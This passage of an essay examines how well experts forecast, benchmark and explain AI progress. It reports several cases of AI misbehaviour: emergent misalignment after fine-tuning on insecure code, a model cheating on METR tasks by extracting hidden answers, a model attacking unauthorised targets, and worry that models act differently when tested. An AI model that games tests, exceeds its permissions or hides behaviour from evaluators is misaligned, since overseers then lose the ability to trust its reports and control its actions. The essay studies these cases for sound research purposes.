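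The experts' forecast was low even compared with past trends. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the survey's opening and the end of the year is one doubling about every 216 days, while METR's long-run figure is 196 days at 50% success. If the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate, the median expert expected progress to be slower than its average since 2019. There may have been reasons to expect that, such as the cost of training, but extending METR's trend line would have given a more accurate forecast.

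### Where forecasters expected too much

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules across all 38 resolved questions. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions suited such rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The comparison covers all topics together, so it doesn't show that a simple trend would have predicted the Olympiad result.

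The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. So a general tendency to underrate new technology does not explain the AI results.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were mostly good. The newsletter AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the medians with what happened:

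| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of these forecasts were easier than they look. FrontierMath's best score was 2% when the survey began, but OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% while the survey was still open, so people who answered late could start from the higher figure. The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who had found the survey through AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may have done well on benchmarks because they already expected fast progress. But they overestimated the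 score on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because some of its questions were faulty. They also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the real figure was $30.4 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third out of the 421, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, with FrontierMath the exception. About a year later she missed in the opposite direction, with software engineering forecasts that seemed much too conservative within a month. If she had raised her forecasts on the assumption that experts always underestimate AI, most of the first set would have been less accurate.

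### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, come closer to measuring what machine learning researchers believe, because they question people who have recently published at the field's main venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare a survey of 738 researchers in 2022 with one of 2,778 in 2023. Both asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Over the six years to 2022, the date had moved by only a year, from 2061 to 2060.

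ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and a 13-year shift in one year suggests that it and the models that followed surprised many researchers. But the answers also depended heavily on the wording. Some researchers were given fixed years and asked for the probability for each, while others were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years. In 2023, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question, and the answer was 2116. They can't fully account for this gap.

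The shift is probably real, since each survey used the same formats. But if changing the format moves the predicted date by 17 years, most researchers presumably don't have a worked-out view of when such machines will arrive, and it's hard to say what it would mean for them to be right.

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. But the dates for 15 of the 18 original tasks were later than in the 2016 survey. By the later respondents' estimates, the 2016 researchers had been too optimistic about many individual tasks, even though the expected date for AI doing every task had moved earlier.

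The expert panel has shifted in the same direction more recently, but by less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a definition that requires it to beat the top tenth of professionals in every desk job. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong and is of little use to a company trying to predict what its next model will do.

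### Predicting particular behaviours

Emergent misalignment is a clear case of a behaviour that experts failed to foresee. Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI and elsewhere reported it in February 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. It gave badly misaligned answers about 6% of the time on a set of questions the team had fixed beforehand, and about 20% of the time on the questions that best brought out the effect. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of attempts.

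Evans told Filan (2025) that the team hadn't been looking for this. They had trained the model for a different project, on whether models can describe their own behavior, and noticed that it rated itself as poorly aligned with human values. Jan Betley, the first author, wondered whether the rating was accurate and started asking the model ordinary questions.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to Evans's posts, which *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes. Asking beforehand matters because surprising results tend to look obvious in hindsight. Many people said afterwards that they had expected this one, and one of them replied that he had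 predicted it and was still surprised. But Evans told 80,000 Hours, in *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that it was "a little survey", so it can't support a precise estimate of how many experts would have predicted the results.

He knows of no theory that predicted the effect either. He now favours the explanation that the model plays a character, the helpful assistant, and that training on insecure code changes the character. A generally malicious assistant fits the examples more easily than one who is kind and honest except when writing Python, because the model's original training text contains many nasty people and hardly any who behave badly only when they write code. This explains why the misalignment mostly disappears if the user in the examples asks for insecure code for a computer security class, since writing it is then helpful.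 It doesn't explain why the model still gives good answers most of the time, or why repeating the same training can produce noticeably different amounts of misalignment.

Testing on small models first would have given little warning of this effect. Weaker models showed much less of it when the team trained them on the same insecure code, possibly because they didn't recognise what was wrong with the code. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. A company can therefore use small models to predict a large model's loss and still not learn from them how the large model will respond to a particular dataset.

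The effect has also appeared unintentionally. Anthropic keeps some models that answer harmful requests so that its staff can measure what a model without safeguards could do. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the company wanted these models only to help with any request, but later found that some had also developed malicious tendencies.

Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can predict parts of it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question, before the narrow training. They could predict from these activations how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after training. This is progress, but it came more than a year after emergent misalignment was discovered and requires knowing which kind of behaviour to look for.

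We can't tell from a famous surprise how often experts are wrong. The team published emergent misalignment partly because it was strange, and researchers rarely write papers about the many training runs that turn out as expected. A fairer test would use experiments that weren't chosen for being surprising. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which one had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five language technology researchers judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgement.

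The majority vote of the five experts was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than tossing a coin. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers, and it was right for 64.4%.

With 45 pairs, these percentages come to 22, 27 and 29 correct answers. The experts' true accuracy could easily be 40% or 60%, and random guessing would get 29 or more right about one time in 27. The 60% for the best experts is also weaker evidence of skill than it appears. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would get about six right on average, or nearly 70%. The real experts agreed with each other a bit more than random guessers would, which lowers that figure somewhat. The pairs were also harder than usual, since the trained model got 77% on the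 full set of 1,585. The study makes it unlikely that experts can usually tell which of two published methods will work better from a description of both, but it doesn't establish that the model beats experts by much.

The result may reflect less badly on the experts than it seems to, because both methods had made it into a paper. Somebody had already thought each was worth trying, and the really bad ideas had mostly been filtered out. A chess coach who can't predict which of two grandmasters will win still knows a lot about chess. But choosing between two plausible methods is a large part of a researcher's job, and here the experts' knowledge gave them little help.

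### How much a failed forecast shows

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, says the survey demonstrates "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment", but a missed forecast may not be enough to show that.

A wrong forecast often doesn't mean that the forecaster misunderstands how models are trained, because the date when a model reaches a given score depends on how much companies spend, whether anyone works on that benchmark, and when they publish. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's contest closed. Had it come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better without knowing anything more about language models. On Cybench, some forecasters in AI Digest's survey guessed low because they wrongly expected companies to be reluctant to report strong hacking abilities.

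People can also forecast well without understanding. They can extend a trend line without knowing why it rises. Wen and colleagues' model is a stronger example because it reached 77% accuracy after training only on past pairs and their winners. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy fell to 48%. Researchers could not read and check what the more accurate version had learned.

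A failed forecast is much stronger evidence of a gap in understanding when the forecaster had all the relevant facts except the outcome. The researchers surveyed about emergent misalignment were nearly in that position. They had to judge what a known kind of model would do after a known kind of training, without guessing anyone's budget or release date, and the real result struck them as far-fetched. Anyone could have predicted the tomato sorter's mistake at dusk from its two weights, but nobody could have predicted the dinner party answer from GPT-4o's weights. The prediction failed because nobody had an explanation of the model's behavior to base it on, and better knowledge of the industry wouldn't have helped.

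The test with pairs of methods lies somewhere in between. The experts had a description of each method but not the details of how it was tuned, and tuning can decide which method wins. Some of their errors must come from lacking those details.

These results don't show that prediction has steadily worsened as models grow. The miss on MATH in 2022 was larger than any of the benchmark misses for 2025, when models were far more capable, but the panel's forecasts for 2026 fell short again. This comparison is rough because the forecasters and benchmarks were different each time. For behaviours, even a rough comparison is impossible, because nobody gave researchers in 2019 a list of results to rate. Repeating that kind of survey every year, with randomly chosen experiments and models of several sizes, would be a better test of whether understanding is falling behind than another decade of guesses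 about when AI will win a mathematics medal.

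## Measuring what current systems can do

Once a company has trained a model, people can test its abilities rather than extrapolate them from past trends. But a test only shows how the model performed with particular instructions, tools and spending limits, and the same model may do much better under other conditions. The difficulty of finding the conditions that bring out everything a model can do is called the elicitation problem. If a model solves 60% of a set of problems without cheating, it may have failed some of the others because of how the testers ran it, so its score is only a lower bound on its ability.

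### How one model got two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on the same day in September 2026.

The main difference was the harness, the scaffold that shows the model each position and passes on its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The two headline runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem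 before acting, but ARC Prize tried every combination:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's results far more than reasoning effort did. Astra did much better with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than without those features at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

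OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that the harness can greatly affect scores.

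ARC Prize publishes two scores for Astra, and neither is more correct than the other. The Standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

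A model's measured performance also depends on its tools and how many attempts it gets. Epoch AI pooled many runs of several models on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model solved. By contrast, 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had found.

More attempts help some models more than others. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so it must have failed every attempt on most of the tasks it failed the first time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency in METR's data. A model's repeated runs on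 a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A tester who repeats a failed run unchanged may therefore learn little about whether the model would succeed with a better harness.

Even the limit on how much text a model can work with during a test can go out of date. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised this limit tenfold for FrontierMath because models kept reaching it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores have differed from Epoch's, possibly because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different subset of problems.

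### Tests that models use up

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. It began with 50 research-level problems, two of which Epoch made public as samples. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model had solved three of the 48 private problems, or 6.3%, and that most leading models had solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected version of the test, which has 41 private problems. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41.

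In about 14 months, models went from solving three of the test's problems to solving all but one, so the test is no longer much use for comparing them. Even a model twice as good at mathematics as Astra could solve at most one more problem.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a harder test that Epoch now has in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It has 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had answered by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and may spend up to $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the problems, for a score of 3%.

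Astra scored 98% on one mathematics test and 3% on another, and a somewhat better model might get almost the same two scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises the view that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, having short tasks, being easy to grade, and covering things that human experts do better than AI. Unlike the older test, FrontierMath Erdős gives up the last of these. No person has solved its problems, so nobody can say how many of the ones Astra missed a more capable model should be able to solve. The $300 limit also brings back the elicitation problem, since Astra might solve more with a larger budget.

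### Tests with mistakes in them

Until June 2026, FrontierMath scores were low partly because of errors in the questions. In a May notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a full human review, the share rose to 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that earlier human reviews had put the error rate at about one in twenty.

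Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had caused Epoch to mark right answers wrong, even a perfect mathematician could not have scored above 62%. The true effect was probably smaller, but there were clear cases. Several models had correctly solved one of the public sample problems as written, but Epoch's answer was wrong because the problem contained a mistake. In January 2026, Epoch also found that its grader had been rejecting correct Tier 4 answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2.

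Errors in a test's official answers are hard to avoid when a single problem can take an expert days, because checking an answer means redoing much of the mathematics. They are also hard to notice while models fail nearly every problem, since a correct response marked wrong looks like another failure. As models improve, these errors may account for a larger share of the responses marked wrong.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath raised every model's score but left the rankings similar. By contrast, the known faults in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects, push scores up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that models can often name the file that contains a bug after reading only the bug report, and that they do so far more often in the projects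 SWE-bench uses than in others. This suggests that those projects were in their training data. Some bug reports also give away the solution, and some of the automated tests accept fixes that don't work. Estimates suggest that these two problems inflated success rates severalfold.

A SWE-bench score may overstate a model's ability, because the model might have recalled a fix that it could not have worked out. When a benchmark is reported to be faulty, readers can't tell whether models are better or worse than their scores until someone identifies the faults.

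Researchers can look for memorisation directly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, while Epoch keeps the other 20 to itself. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised answers, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see. It solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back. The samples are too small to show a real difference, but there is no sign of cheating by OpenAI in these results. Researchers can also test a model on material too recent for it to have seen. OpenAI worried that older software vulnerabilities might have affected Astra's hacking scores, so it built a test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Such a test works only until a company trains a model on text from those months.

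### When the tasks are too short

A benchmark can have correct answers and still be unable to measure a strong model. METR (2026) had this difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon it tried to estimate in June. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

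| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The first figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of such work.

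All three methods have a flaw. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task properly, when it may have found an easier way. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged, from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research. That may well be right, but a measurement should be able to detect a model that has broken away from the trend.

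Cheating has such a large effect because the long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds on 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks, a logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 170 hours. If the model succeeds on 85% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve reaches 50% at about 2,900 hours. METR fits its curve to many tasks rather than two points, so its estimates are steadier, but they become unstable for the same reason when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks.

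Nguyen and Fithian's statistical critique, published in October, gives another reason to distrust very long horizons. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours assumes that tasks keep getting harder for models at the same rate beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to take this for granted. Difficulty levels off between 2 and 30 minutes, and it could do so again at greater lengths. It would be worth checking for this in the much longer tasks in METR's November results.

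METR's chart probably tracks a real improvement in software skills, even if "a task of so many hours" is a questionable unit for it. Despite their critique, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their curves nearly coincide with METR's. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. For other kinds of work, the unit may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian cite two earlier studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed.

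### Results about models that are no longer current

Even a good measurement can be out of date by the time people read it. According to Epoch's record, the leading model changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. ICLR 2026 took submissions in September and held its conference about 30 weeks later, in April. At that rate, the lead would have changed about four times between a paper's submission and its presentation.

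This comparison exaggerates the problem when a new leader is only slightly better than the old one. In September 2026, for instance, Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index of capabilities, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Researchers can also post a paper online long before the conference. But the comparison also understates the problem, because the 30 weeks don't include the time researchers spent running the experiments and writing them up, which can take much longer when the study involves people.

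An Oxford study found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how users asked their questions. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT was running on GPT-5.2 by the time Axios discussed the study in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* in February 2026. Another study, led by a Brown University researcher, tested models as old as GPT-3 to see whether AI therapy breaches ethical standards. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

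Findings about old models often carry over to new ones, but this depends on what the finding is about. The Oxford study measured the rate of wrong answers with three models that few people would now choose for medical advice, so researchers would have to measure it again for current ones. But users' behavior partly explains the wrong answers. A patient who leaves out an important symptom when describing a headache to GPT-4o will probably leave it out with a newer model too. The newer model might ask about the missing symptom, so this explanation may also stop applying. Still, the study gives researchers a good reason to test the next model with ordinary people typing their own questions, and not only with tidy exam cases.

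Findings about measurement methods stay valid longest. An error in a mathematics problem affects the test of every model given that problem, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning will handicap any later model that relies on its reasoning. Comparisons between models also tend to hold up better than the scores themselves, as FrontierMath's similar rankings before and after the correction suggest. These comparisons stop being useful once nobody uses the models.

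Evidence that a model can do something generally stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. If an old model could write a working exploit for a security hole, newer ones very likely can too, unless the company has trained them to refuse. Claims about what AI can't do have turned out wrong much more often. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it solved. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra has since used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

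Measurements of how often a model misbehaves are among the findings that go out of date fastest, because companies try to change this behaviour with every release. OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, attacked something outside the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra, a later model, did so 0% of the time. Astra's result is hard to interpret, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. METR had observed Sol reasoning about its test environment, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

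## Explaining why a trained model behaves as it does

Astra's clean result on unauthorised attacks would be easier to interpret if someone could explain what the model computes before it acts.

### Kinds of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, looked at systems such as spam filters and credit scoring and distinguished three reasons they can be opaque: a company or government may keep a system's workings secret, the person looking may lack the training to follow them, or the system's size and the way machine learning produces it may make it hard for anyone to follow. Publishing the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic would remove the secrecy, and a few years of study would provide the training. But Anthropic's own engineers already have both the documents and the training, and their models are still opaque to them.

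In a 2009 paper on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a stricter definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all its relevant elements. Whether large models are essentially opaque to people depends on which elements are relevant. If every weight is relevant, they are opaque, because a person reading one weight a second without a break would need about 2,200 years to read a model with 70 billion weights. But a much shorter list of facts may be enough to explain a model's behavior, just as a mechanic can explain why a car won't start without knowing where every atom in the battery is. Nobody can tell from the number of weights whether a shorter list would be enough.

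Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher, distinguished three levels at which a person can see into a computer system in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). The tomato sorter, which called a ripe tomato unripe because the photograph was dark, is transparent at all three:

| Level | What a person knows | Tomato sorter | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The procedure that the whole system follows | It relies mostly on brightness | Mostly unknown |
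| Structural | How the code carries out that procedure | One line multiplies two measurements by two weights | Builders know the code, but not which weights do which part of the work |
| Run | What happened on one occasion | The photograph at dusk scored −0.35 | Builders can record every number, but there are far too many to read |

A builder who opened such a record might find the value 0.42 at neuron 456, an example from *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024). In the tomato sorter, every number stands for something with a name, such as redness. A large network mixes its inputs repeatedly, so the number at neuron 456 no longer stands for anything the builder could name.

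### The argument that builders don't understand their models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". An article on interpretability from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business quotes him, and in it the Anthropic researcher Ted Sumers compares making a model to growing a plant.

The argument behind these remarks is roughly that builders write the training procedure, not the function that the finished model computes, and they can't work out from the procedure what the model will do. Understanding a system requires being able to explain its outputs or predict how they would change under different conditions, so on this argument builders don't understand their models.

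The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone who couldn't have predicted a model's behaviour might still come to understand it by studying the finished model, much as biologists study cells they didn't design. The argument also depends on the claim that nobody has managed this, which has to be checked against the results of interpretability research.

For the most part, builders specify only a model's training, though they can train it further when they dislike what it does. If a company rewarded a model for refusing to help with weapons, its staff know in one sense why the model refuses. But that explanation covers only the model's history, and they can't predict from it whether the model will also refuse a novelist who asks how a character might build a bomb.

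The claim that builders can't derive the behaviour also needs qualifying, because running the same procedure again, with the same data and random starting values, should produce much the same model. The procedure therefore determines the behaviour, but rerunning it only gives the builders another set of weights they can't explain. Emergent misalignment is better evidence for the claim, since the researchers knew exactly how they had trained GPT-4o on insecure code and no theory had predicted the result.

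Philosophers disagree most about what understanding requires. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that people can use a model to understand something without knowing the model's inner workings, provided that good evidence connects the model to that thing. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 is an example. According to Chicago Booth, it has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and there is no easy way to examine what it has learned about them. A biologist who has checked some of its predictions in a laboratory can still use a predicted shape to explain why a drug sticks to one protein and not to another. She then understands the protein better, but not AlphaFold2. Sullivan's argument supports the view that opaque models can teach us about the world, but it doesn't show that builders understand their models.

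A more serious objection is that understanding comes in degrees. Demichelis describes methods that explain a single decision without explaining the whole model. One of them, LIME, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. It can show, for example, which parts of a photograph led an image classifier to output "wolf". A classifier trained only on photographs of wolves in snow may be responding to the snow. An engineer who discovers this can explain why the classifier labeled a husky as a wolf and predict that it will make the same mistake with other dogs in snow. Even if she doesn't know what any individual neuron does, she has met the argument's standard for understanding, at least for that kind of mistake.

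Builders often understand particular failures of their models, and they understand average error very well, so it is too blunt to say that they do not understand their models. They mostly lack an understanding of the functional level in Creel's scheme, which is the procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

### A network that researchers could explain

The best-known attempt to recover such a procedure in full is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours: 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. The researchers trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

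The dimensions given in the paper imply that the network had about 227,000 weights. A person reading one weight a second would finish in 63 hours and learn almost nothing about how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues instead looked at how the network's internal numbers changed as the inputs changed, and found that these numbers rose and fell in regular waves. They used the waves to work out the following procedure.

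The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, so each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a full turn. It then combines the two inputs into the angle for their sum, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

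Next, it compares that angle with the angle for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, as it is when c is the right answer. Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, the network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately. It then adds these cosines for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

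One frequency would hardly be enough. These are the scores for 100 + 30, giving all five frequencies equal weight for simplicity:

| Candidate answer | Score from k = 14 alone | Score from all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

At frequency k = 14, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so 25 lands almost exactly where 17 does. The other frequencies separate the two. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, about half the right answer's score.

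Many procedures would give the right answers, so the researchers had to show that the network used this one. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also tested this by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its scores made it much worse, while removing everything except those frequencies cut its loss by 70%. When they removed the sine and cosine signals that carry the five frequencies from the neurons to the scores, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of ln(113), or 4.73, from guessing at random among 113 answers.

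Knowing the procedure also helped to explain a delayed jump in performance during training, which researchers call grokking. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on new pairs until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it fairly suddenly started to get them right. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and found that it had been building the procedure gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers. But the team knew which frequencies to track only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

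Within months, other researchers reported that similar networks add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, worked with 59 hours instead of 113 and varied the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that sets how much each piece of the input counts. In Nanda and colleagues' procedure, which they call the Clock, attention helps to multiply the two inputs. When they fixed attention at a constant value, the network appeared to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and work out which slice of the circle it fell in. They call this the Pizza, and it gives a slightly different score:

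score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. The two accounts therefore differ on which sums are hard for a network. For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 33% of sums right with only one circle and 91% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle generally aren't on another.

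Researchers now dispute whether these are really two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks follow one abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one is left. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder is enough to identify it alone. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. It found the same disc-shaped pattern in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network, and concluded that the pure Clock doesn't arise in practice.

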